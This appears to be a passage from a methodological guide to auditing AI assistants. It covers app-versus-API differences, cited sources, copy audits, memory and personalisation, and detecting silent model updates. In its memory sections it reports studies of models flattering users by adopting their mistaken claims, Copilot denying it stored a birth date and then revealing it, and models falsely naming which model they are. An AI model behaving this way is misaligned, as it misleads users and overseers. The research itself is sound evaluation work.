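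ChatGPT's app did better than its API in this audit, but the app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more capable one. Steel and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the app's safeguards or the different model made it safer. Their results also show that an average over assistants, like the headline figures on suicide, can show that apps are safer even when one company's app is no safer than its API.

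### Sources for news, health and shopping

In answers about the news, the choice of sources can matter as much as the wording. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the sources that ChatGPT cited in its web interface and through the API. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks in German-speaking countries.

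On the web, about 13% of the assistant's references came from the websites of two newspapers, Welt and Bild, compared with 2% through the API. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6% on the web and 12.2% through the API. The API relied more on little-known sites and on encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, which made up almost 15% of its citations.

Welt and Bild belong to Axel Springer, which licenses its journalism to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* says the deal will add recent content to ChatGPT, so the licence might explain why these papers appear so often in the web version. But the public broadcasters' share was also nearly three times as high there, which suggests that the web version favours well-known outlets generally. The two newspapers' share was more than six times as high, so the licence may have raised it further. Comparing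 them with equally popular newspapers that have no licence would be a better test.

Asking for a wider range of sources multiplied the number of sites by 1.9 on the web and by 1.4 through the API, but some of the added sites were propaganda outlets or addresses that don't exist. The mix also changed from week to week, so five weeks in one language region can't establish a lasting ratio. News results may not carry over to other companies either, because arrangements with news outlets differ between companies. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by a British think tank, points out that AI companies pay for some outlets' work and leave out others that block access.

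For mental health questions, the gap between product and API in the types of sites cited ranged from very small to very large. In *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), volunteers asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview the same questions five times each in June and July 2026. The researchers then put the questions to an API model from each company and sorted the cited sites into nine types, such as government, academic and commercial. The table shows how much each type's share of the English citations differed between product and API.

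| Product and API model | Average difference (points) | Largest difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity and Sonar | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Google AI Overview and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-5.4 mini | 10.6 | 44.2 |

The largest difference was in government sites, which supplied 26.4% of ChatGPT's citations and 70.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's, partly because the API model often didn't search. It searched only 12% of the time when given a plain question, but 88% of the time when the researchers added "List your sources". Sonar always searches, which may be one reason it matched Perplexity closely. Commercial health sites had a larger share in all three products than in the matching APIs, but the difference was 1.7 points for Perplexity and 22.7 points for ChatGPT.

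Nguyen and colleagues did not know which models the free products used, and they describe the API models as plausible stand-ins. The small OpenAI model was probably the weakest match. The collection rules also differed. Volunteers were told to rerun a question up to five times if a product gave no sources, while the API script recorded the first answer. This could make the products look more likely to cite sources than they are.

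*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of shopping advice, provides a baseline that many of these comparisons lack. In September 2026, the team took 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites. A fraction of a second after each answer arrived, they sent the same question to the matching API. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of websites cited in both by the number of different websites cited in either. Two lists of three websites with one in common overlap by 1/5, or 20%.

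| Answers compared | ChatGPT overlap (%) | Gemini overlap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two repeats on the website | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Two repeats through the API | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Website and API | 12.0 | 14.8 |

The sources ChatGPT cited on its website and through its API overlapped by 12%, compared with 26% between repeated answers on the website, so switching between the two roughly halved the overlap. It also changed the kind of source. ChatGPT cited technology reviewers more often on its website and manufacturers more often through the API, whereas Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through its API than on its website. Gemini's website named the model it used. ChatGPT's did not, and the researchers could only ask the assistant, whose answer they couldn't verify. Some of the difference may therefore come from the website and API using different models.

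### Assistants inside search pages and shops

Google offers both the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the shopping questions to both and found that the two products' cited websites overlapped by 9.8%. This was well below the overlap when questions were repeated within one product, which was 29.8% for Gemini and 45.9% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT and Gemini overlapped by 5.4%, so two products from the same company can differ almost as much as products from different companies.

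The AI products also differed in how personal their advice sounded. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

Search pages may also lack an AI answer. The researchers recovered an AI Overview from only 134 of 351 searches. An average of the summaries that appear covers only the searches for which Google showed one, so the tester should separately report how often a summary appeared. The tester also has to choose which sources to count, because an AI Overview has links in the text and a longer list in a side panel.

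Products that use the same model can still search differently. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems compared Google's ordinary results with four AI systems on more than 4,600 queries. Two of the four used GPT-4o, one in a version made for search and the other with search as an optional tool. The systems differed in when and how they searched, so knowing that a product uses GPT-4o is not enough to predict its sources.

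A company that builds on another firm's API may not get the safeguards in that firm's own app. For example, a wellbeing app built on one of the APIs that Cantor and colleagues tested might answer very-high-risk questions as directly as the API does, or it might do better if its developer has added a filter. Finding out would require testing the wellbeing app itself.

Embedded assistants can also have failures of their own. Harvey and colleagues found one in Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon built on its own model and connected to its product catalogue. Speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "is". When questions about a particular product left it out, Rufus failed on 25 of 36, searching for other products instead of answering. When the verb was included, it answered 6 of 108 incorrectly. A general-purpose model tested through an API has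 no catalogue to search, so it could not have made this mistake.

### Rebuilding a product to test it

Some products have no API and are slow to test by hand. In a copy audit, researchers rebuild such a product by giving its instructions to the model behind it, then test the copy automatically. Harvey and colleagues set out when this is reasonable:

- The team lacks the time or money to test the real product fully.
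- It knows which model the product uses and can reach that model through an API.
- It knows the product's system prompt.
- It can reproduce the product's other safeguards, or it leaves the behaviour they affect out of the test.

The researchers give Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring assistant, as an example of a good candidate for copying. Khan Academy had named the underlying model, and the researchers could obtain what looked like the system prompt. But Khanmigo used a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one should not be tested on sums.

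Rufus was a much worse candidate for copying because Amazon has published neither its model nor its instructions. Harvey and colleagues copied it anyway to see how well the method worked, giving GPT-4o mini a prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, which they couldn't verify. The copy let them test 1,620 prompts instead of 720. It had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they couldn't check whether its answers were correct and compared only how often it seemed unsure, for example by asking for clarification.

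The copy and the real Rufus agreed on this for more than 90% of shared prompts. Agreement this high can occur by chance when a behaviour is rare. If two unrelated systems each seemed unsure 5% of the time, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts. More convincing evidence that the copy resembles the real Rufus is that both did worse on prompts in minority dialects. However, testing the copy could not have revealed the most serious fault found in the real Rufus, its mistaken product searches.

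The invented team could consider a copy audit for its office tool. If the tool's maker disclosed the model and instructions, the team could run all 80 items on the copy and check 20 of them by hand in the real tool, repeating each five times. At two minutes an answer, the check would take a little over three hours. But with the variances assumed earlier, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more with 20 items, so a copy that differed from the real tool by 10 points could still pass.

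A copy of the product is more useful for finding causes. Harvey and colleagues suggest changing one part of the copy at a time, such as the system prompt, and seeing how the results change. The team could then test its explanation on a few items in the real product. For claims about what users receive, a small sample from the real product is usually better than a large sample from a copy whose model or prompt is uncertain.

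### Why one correction factor doesn't work

The suicide study shows that adjusting API scores to predict an app's scores can be very inaccurate, even for the same assistants in the same two months. Overall, direct answers were 15.2 points less common in the apps than through the API, or about 0.80 times as common. The table applies each of these differences as a correction to the API results for the two highest levels of risk.

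| Risk level | API (%) | API minus 15.2 points (%) | API times 0.80 (%) | Actual app (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 48.4 |
| Very high | 24.8 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 4.6 |

Both corrections predict far too many direct answers in the apps. At very high risk, subtraction gives twice the true figure, and multiplication gives more than four times the true figure. A separate correction for each risk level would fit these results, but it could still fail for an individual assistant.

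For other behaviour, the correction would have to go in the opposite direction. The apps gave fewer direct answers about suicide, but when Klem and Peters and the Stanford team tested Claude and Gemini on personal disputes, both sided with the user more often in their apps than through their APIs. A filter that catches dangerous requests would not stop flattery. The direction also varied in how often ChatGPT cited encyclopedias. These citations were more common through the API in the German news study, but in the mental health study they made up 6.3% of the product's English citations and none of the API model's.

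A tester can still use API results to predict an app's behaviour if the correction comes from the same assistant, the same kind of question and roughly the same date. The tester therefore needs a sample of app answers for each behaviour of interest, and a new sample after an update. The invented team tests all 80 items on all three surfaces, so it can report each surface's own score without a correction.

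## Testing across repeated sessions and memory

Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may get different answers from someone who opened an account this morning. The invented team has kept past use from affecting its results by starting every session fresh with memory off, so it can't yet make claims about returning users. To do that, it has to test accounts that have a history, and several things can change the answers those accounts get.

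### Long conversations, stored memory and updates

Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken opinion more often in June than it did in April. The user may have asked the June questions at the end of long conversations, or in new sessions to which the product had added stored facts about the user. The provider may also have updated the assistant in May, in which case the change would affect even people who had never used it before.

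In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured conversation length and personal information separately. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each inviting the model to agree with a claim, and sent them to 14 models. They counted how often a model endorsed a claim it should have corrected.

Putting 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions before the message lowered that rate by 1.45 percentage points. A one-paragraph profile of the invented person, placed directly before the message, raised it by 6.97 points, while a profile of somebody else barely changed it. With the long conversation between the profile and the message, the rate was 2.42 points above the baseline. Since the long conversation alone lowered the rate by 1.45 points, the profile must have added 3.87, which a tester who saw only the combined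 figure would underestimate. The profile's effect varied widely between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

Longer context can also increase agreement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated chats raised agreement by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Their main experiment used real chat histories from 38 students at US colleges, who took their everyday questions to GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal disputes in which the user was in the wrong. They gave the models either no context, the student's whole chat history, or a memory profile that a model had generated from it. The table shows how often the answers found no fault with the user.

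| Model | No context (%) | Change with whole history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no clear change | no clear change |

For three of the models, a short summary of the person had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the summary also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain some of the difference. The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because they come from a regression that lets the effect differ by gender and politics. As the equation is written, the estimates mainly describe the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals.

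### Accounts that separate the effects

A team can isolate each effect by choosing which accounts to compare.

| Comparison | Timing | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same question in a new session and after a long unrelated conversation, on fresh accounts | Same day | Conversation length |
| An account with a scripted history and a fresh account | Same day | The history, and anything else that differs about an older account |
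| The account with a history, memory on and memory off | Same day | Stored memory |
| A fresh account now and another fresh account some weeks ago | Different days | An update to the product |

An older account may differ from a fresh one in more than memory, since it may also be in a provider's experiment or have a newer menu. These differences remain when memory is off, so the team needs to compare the accounts with memory off to tell them apart from memory's effects. Testing both accounts on the same day keeps the team from mistaking an update for an effect of memory.

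Researchers usually create the history themselves with simulated-user accounts. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) describes a small early example with six ChatGPT and Replika accounts. The researchers gave the accounts an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number, waited a day, then asked what would happen to the account after its owner's death.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, used the same approach on five products in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They used the web interfaces because the companies' APIs don't include the products' long-term memory. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details that were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. They revealed these details in about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, while doing ordinary tasks and without asking the assistant to remember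 anything. They then questioned the assistant on each account with all memory on, with the chat history deleted, and with everything deleted, repeating each test three times. The study took about 3,800 sessions.

After identical scripts and with the chat history deleted, ChatGPT still had 67 of the 83 details (81%), while Copilot had 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. Two products given the same history may therefore be working from quite different information about the user.

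The memories that users could see contained about 20% less than the products had stored, so a tester can't rely on them as a full record. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot directly for the user's birth date, it denied having it, then gave it in answer to a different prompt. The researchers also had to drop Perplexity and Meta AI because both removed their memory features during the study. A team should therefore record every day whether the feature is still available and switched on.

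When an assistant gives a returning user a poor answer, Cheng and colleagues find which part of its memory failed by asking it separately for each fact the answer required. If it can state them all, it failed to use the facts it had. If it can't state one, they check whether it could do so just after the user mentioned that fact. If it couldn't, it had failed to store the fact; otherwise, it later failed to retrieve it. On a real product, these questions should come after the main test, because an answer that repeats a fact also puts it back into the chat history.

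Some accounts should also hold the same number of sessions on neutral subjects, so that the team can separate the effect of personal information from the effect of using the product a lot. These sessions should contain no personal details about anyone, because in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, conversations full of personal detail raised agreement by about 2 points even when the details belonged to a different invented person.

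### When the test questions enter memory

Carry-over happens when a test question changes the answers to later ones. If a tester asks which credit cards to apply for, the product may store that the user is looking for a credit card. A question about holidays from the same account the next week may then get an answer about reward points. The product can store such details without being asked. Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had asked for only 4% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory.

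In the invented example, a single app account with memory on would receive each item 60 times over 12 waves. Besides making the product seem to change, this might lead the assistant to repeat its earlier answers. The repeats would then agree more than they should, and the error ranges would be too narrow.

Deleting an assistant's memory between waves doesn't reliably erase it. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chat history and the stored memories, then waited 48 hours because providers say deletion can take time. All five products still revealed some of the deleted details, though far fewer than before, so a cleared account is not equivalent to a new one.

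**Temporary chats**, which a product does not save, keep the test questions out of memory. The team can use them to test how memory affects answers only if those chats can still read what the product stored earlier. To check, the team can give an account an unusual fact in a normal chat, wait two days, and ask for it in a temporary one. If the assistant doesn't know the fact, the team can still use temporary chats to test with memory off.

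**Parallel accounts** are safer but take more work. The team gives several accounts the same history, tests each on only one date, and then retires it, so no account has questions from an earlier wave in its memory.

Carry-over can still occur within that one day, from the first item to the eightieth. **Counterbalanced order** gives each account the items in a different order, which spreads carry-over evenly because no item always comes last. It also lets the team measure carry-over. If items score differently when they come late in the day on some accounts and early in the day on others, the questions are affecting each other.

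Researchers testing open-source assistants can avoid all this by restoring a clean copy of the software before every run. For a commercial product, a new account is the closest equivalent.

### Simulated users and real accounts

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that accounts scripted with fixed rules can be "flat", or too predictable to stand in for people, and proposes using AI agents to run them instead. Agents may behave more like people, but they will behave differently on each account, which makes it harder to give two accounts the same history.

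*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* is the main comparison of simulated users with real ones. For this field evaluation, Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users enter 13 prompts from their own accounts, starting a new chat for each. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or college majors. Two were medicine and biology questions from MMLU, and two asked for simple moral judgements and came from another standard test. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user information.

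When asked for companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in real accounts. The figures for Patagonia were 91% and 37%. On all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more in real accounts than through the API.

The researchers tried three ways of imitating real users through the API:

- **History** put a randomly chosen real conversation before the prompt, taken from a public collection called WildChat.
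- **Retrieval** used the conversations in that collection that most resembled the prompt.
- **Profile** gave the model a short description of an invented person, for instance a mayor who cares about rural health, followed by five everyday facts.

The profiles came closest to the real accounts, but they tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real users got. One likely reason is that every simulated user had a full profile, whereas some real accounts have little or nothing stored. On one of the MMLU questions, the answers varied less with the profiles than with real accounts. The assistant gave all four possible answers across the real accounts, and with the profiles it came near that spread but picked the right answer more often.

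The drop from 93% to 35% can't be attributed entirely to personalisation. The real users were in the app and the comparison runs went through the API, so the app's system prompt and other layers may also have changed the recommendations. Asking the same questions on the same days from fresh accounts in the app would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of the app.

The volunteers also introduced some noise. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished it. The researchers checked 32 working links to the volunteers' chats and found earlier conversation in four, even though the volunteers had been told to start a new chat each time. Because the questions came in random order, the earlier conversation didn't always affect the same prompts.

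In another test, ten simulated users each put 514 MMLU questions to the models. The spread between the scores for different users was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without user information. A model's published score may therefore be slightly too high for people whose accounts have a history.

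Both models are now old. Newer studies have tested current products or used real people's histories, but none has yet done both. Jarin and colleagues tested the 2026 products, but they measured what the products stored, not how the stored information changed answers to ordinary questions. Jain and colleagues used real people's histories to measure changes in answers, but they replayed those histories through APIs.

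### Stored memory and flattery

Most recent research on memory is about whether it makes assistants agree with users too readily. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compare giving a model an old conversation with giving it memories extracted from that conversation. In their MIST tests, a simulated user expresses a misconception in a short conversation, and a model later answers a question on the subject. The model sees no context, the whole conversation, or the memories that one of three commercial services (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) extracted from it. The researchers count how often the model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without context.

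| What GPT-5.2 saw | Switched on moral questions (%) | Switched on science questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context, asked again | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole conversation | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2 | 3.5 |

The row without context is a control that shows how often the model switches by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar result on the moral questions, with 1.6% for the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. Mem0 supplied only 47 tokens on average for those questions, about two sentences, so the length of the text can't be the reason for the higher rate.

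Bensal and colleagues attribute the problem to extraction, which tends to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A scripted history therefore has to specify how the user reacts to disagreement, because a script in which the user accepts the correction may hide almost all of the effect.

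Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested seven memory systems with two models and got a different result for whole conversations. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory, 61.7% with the whole conversation and 56% to 63% with the memory systems. It adopted the user's mistaken view in 18.7% of answers without memory, 32.7% with the whole conversation and 32% to 43% with the memory systems. Most of the harm therefore occurred even when the model read the conversation directly instead of using a memory system.

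The difference between the two studies may come from their scripts. MIST's conversations include an assistant's replies to the misconception, while in MemSyco-Bench the mistaken belief appears as a natural remark about the user's experience or habits. A team that wants to attribute a change to memory software should therefore include the whole conversation as a comparison.

MemSyco-Bench also tests whether a model follows the newer of two preferences. DeepSeek used the outdated one in 16.3% of answers when it had the whole conversation and in 41.4% with Mem0. Failing to retrieve the right memory was not the main problem overall. With Qwen3-8B, the other model, three of the memory systems had retrieved the relevant memory for about 61% of the wrong answers.

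The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which placed between 4 and 16 invented memories in the system prompts of 18 models. The median failure rate was 97% on 200 samples that test for flattery and 53% on another 200 that test for leakage, where a memory from one part of life influences the answer to an unrelated question. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 59% and 4%.

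These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test with a search procedure that favoured memories and questions likely to make models fail. They also counted a sample as failed if any of three answers failed. If each answer had a 22% chance of failing, at least one of the three would fail about 53% of the time, so the median leakage rate for single answers could be as low as 22%. But memory was clearly a cause, because swapping in memories from other samples cut leakage failures to between a half and a twelfth of their original level.

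PersistBench includes 100 questions where memory should help. They are a useful check on the rest of the benchmark, because a low leakage score can simply mean that the model makes little use of memory. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of samples, but it also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two open-source personal assistants that decide what to save in notes for their own later use. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user put forward a dubious claim over five turns. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new session.

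Answers still relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is well above zero because the questions tend to prompt the same mistake even from an assistant that has never seen the claim.

Some of the 32.5-point difference may come from selection, since an assistant may save the claims it already finds convincing. Comparing runs of the same task still gives a difference of 28.4 points. The researchers also firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim. In Hermes-Agent, this reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs and failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. If saving the claim raises the failure rate by about 30 points, an 8.6-point drop in saving should have lowered failures by only about 2.6 points, not 6. The instruction probably made the model more sceptical in general, so this experiment doesn't isolate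 the effect of saving the claim either.

Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, failures were still more than twice as common after the assistant had saved the claim (40.8% compared with 16.8%).

| Study | What the researchers tested | Where the memory came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
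| Wang, Ho and Koyejo | ChatGPT and Gemini, in real users' accounts | The users' own history |
| Jarin and colleagues | Five consumer products | Scripted conversations |
| Mao and colleagues | Two open-source personal assistants | Notes the assistant chose to write |
| Bensal and colleagues | Five models with three commercial memory services | Scripted conversations |
| Xiang and colleagues | Two models with seven memory systems | Scripted conversations |
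| Jain and colleagues | Five models through APIs | Two weeks of real chats |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 18 models | Invented memories in the system prompt |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 14 models | Invented profiles and conversations |

None of the six studies of flattery used the built-in memory of a consumer chat app. They show that stored memories can make many models more agreeable, but the size of the effect could be quite different in the ChatGPT or Claude apps, since each company decides what to store and how to present it to the model.

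### A trial with people who came back

Scripted accounts also leave out how people change as they get used to an assistant. *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers' five-day trial of relationship advice, followed 992 people through 4,960 conversations. It mostly measured the people rather than the quality of the answers.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, knew the participant's questionnaire answers, or had no personal information. Without the group that had no personalisation, the researchers could easily have mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of memory.

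In the first session, participants whose chatbot was going to have memory were less inclined to follow its advice than the group without personalisation, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that the system prompts caused this, because both personalised versions had instructions on how to personalise and the other version did not. A team that compares memory on with memory off should also test both on a fresh account, where stored information can't cause any difference.

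Memory may also have changed what people typed. Participants in all three groups shared more about themselves each day, and the number of personal details rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered them. This result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of outcomes tested. If it holds, real users' accounts will accumulate personal information faster than expected from a script based on first-day conversations.

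About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the fifth, at similar rates in the three groups. Uneven drop-out would have been more serious, because people who keep using a chatbot they dislike are probably unusual.

### Four weeks with the invented assistant

In the invented example, the team adds a test of returning users in the chat app. On each account with a history, the team runs three scripted sessions a week for four weeks, always with the same messages from the invented user. To measure the effect, it asks all 80 questions in a fixed probe set at weeks 0, 2 and 4.

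| Week | Accounts | Scripted sessions | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 fresh | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 5 fresh | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 5 with a history | 30 | 800 |
| 4 | 5 fresh | 0 | 400 |
| 4 | 5 with a history | 60 | 800 |

The test needs 25 accounts, 90 scripted sessions and 2,800 answers. On each account, the assistant answers the probe questions on a single day, in a random order specific to that account, and the team then retires the account. On accounts with a history, the assistant answers the questions twice, first with memory on and then with memory off. If the round with memory off came first, its questions might be saved to memory before the second round. Fresh accounts have memory on, so the probe questions can affect each other as much there as on the accounts with a history.

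The invented results might look like this, as the percentage of answers that pass:

| Week | Fresh accounts | With a history, memory on | With a history, memory off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | – | – |
| 2 | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| 4 | 82 | 70 | 81 |

The score for returning users fell from 90 to 70. Fresh accounts fell by 8 points between weeks 2 and 4, which points to an update that affected everyone. The other 12 points are the gap between the two kinds of account at week 4. Memory is the likely cause of that gap, because the gap almost disappears when the team switches memory off. If the team had tested only returning users, it might have blamed memory for all 20 points.

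The test can reliably detect a gap of about 8 points at week 2 and 9.5 points at week 4, according to the formula used for comparing surfaces. The week 4 limit is higher because the lower scores there bring more chance variation. The 12-point gap is therefore fairly convincing, but the 6-point gap at week 2 is only suggestive. Both limits are somewhat too low, because the product may store a fact on one account and miss it on another with the same script, and what it stored can affect all 80 answers from that account. The team should calculate a score for each account before comparing the groups. If the five accounts in a group differ widely, adding accounts will help more than adding items.

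The gap also doubled between weeks 2 and 4, and this design can't show why. The extra six sessions may have given the assistant more information to use, or the update may have changed how the product uses memories it already had. Fresh accounts can't reveal a change in how existing memories are used because they have none from earlier weeks.

To find out, the team could prepare five more accounts with six sessions each by week 2, leave them unused, and test them with memory on at week 4. That would take 30 more sessions and 400 more answers. If these accounts scored about 76, 6 points below the fresh ones, the extra sessions would be the more likely explanation for the growth. A score near 70 would suggest that the update caused it.

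## Finding out which version answered

The falling scores on fresh accounts in the invented four-week test suggest that the provider updated the assistant. To confirm this without relying on its own scores, the team can start with what the provider publishes, then use statistical tests that detect changes in the assistant's answers.

### What providers disclose

| Source | What a tester learns | What stays hidden |
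| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot name | Which fixed weights the provider promises | Changes to servers, filters and routing |
| Alias | The model family | When the name last moved to a new version |
| Label in the app | The menu entry | The exact weights, and often any fallback or experiment |
| Release notes | A date and the provider's description | Unannounced changes, and the day a change reached a given account |
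| Published system prompt | The instructions for some chats | The instructions for other chats, such as those with search on |
| Data returned with an API answer | The version name the provider reports | Anything about the app |

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a current model name for as long as the name lasts. Its *Model IDs and versioning* says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". It moves its "latest" aliases to each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email, so someone on the team has to check for those emails.

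The meaning of an alias can also change. In June 2026, OpenAI described chat-latest as the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT. By August, OpenAI described it as the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and by October the description also included Business and Enterprise customers. Neither later description mentions free users, so a team that has used the alias since June as a stand-in for the free app may no longer be testing the model that free users get.

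It is hard to find out when an alias switched from one snapshot to another. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asks when the name gpt-4o began pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply lists the snapshot each alias points to, but not the dates of the changes. In another thread, *Feature Request*, researchers ask OpenAI for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model, so that its behaviour can't change after they publish their results.

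The simplest remedy is to look up the alias in every wave. OpenAI's API returns a version name with each answer. Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen* ("Retrieve a model") documents a lookup that takes an alias and returns the full model name. If someone had recorded these names for gpt-5-chat-latest, the record might have helped date the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found between August and October 2025.

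Apps disclose less about which version is running. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the Gemini app did not signal the change, according to 9to5Google. OpenAI used the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol, for two versions in different products. Asking the assistant which model it is doesn't help either. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. It also found that, given a suitable system prompt, every model tested as a substitute claimed to be the model it had replaced.

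Release notes usually give one date for an update, but users may get it on different days. In a staged rollout, the provider moves a growing share of accounts to the new version. In an A/B test, it gives randomly chosen accounts different versions and compares the results. A team that spreads its repeated tests across several accounts may notice either one, because answers from some accounts may change while the others stay the same.

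### Detecting a change from one token

Some APIs return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone, since a token's probability can fall from 60% to 55% without changing most answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this to get a sample from each of two dates. For each candidate token they average the log probability on each date, then calculate

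S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where a and b are a token's averages on the first and second dates and n is the number of tokens. Suppose "Hello" moves from −0.4 to −0.7 and "Hi" from −1.5 to −1.4. Then S is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

Log probabilities also vary when the system hasn't changed, so the researchers use a permutation test to check how large S could be by chance. They pool the samples, shuffle them at random into two new groups, recalculate S, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the original.

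The accuracy test used 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by retraining the models slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. The table reports AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it sends each hour | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | One request for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
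| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the quiz is its lower price. It also did better on very small changes, reliably detecting the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the quiz needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half.

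Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) from 10 providers every hour for over four months, collecting 1.7 million responses. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

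Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. When the researchers asked some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The threshold was so strict that the test probably raised few false alarms and missed many small changes.

The main obstacle is limited access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens on its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities.

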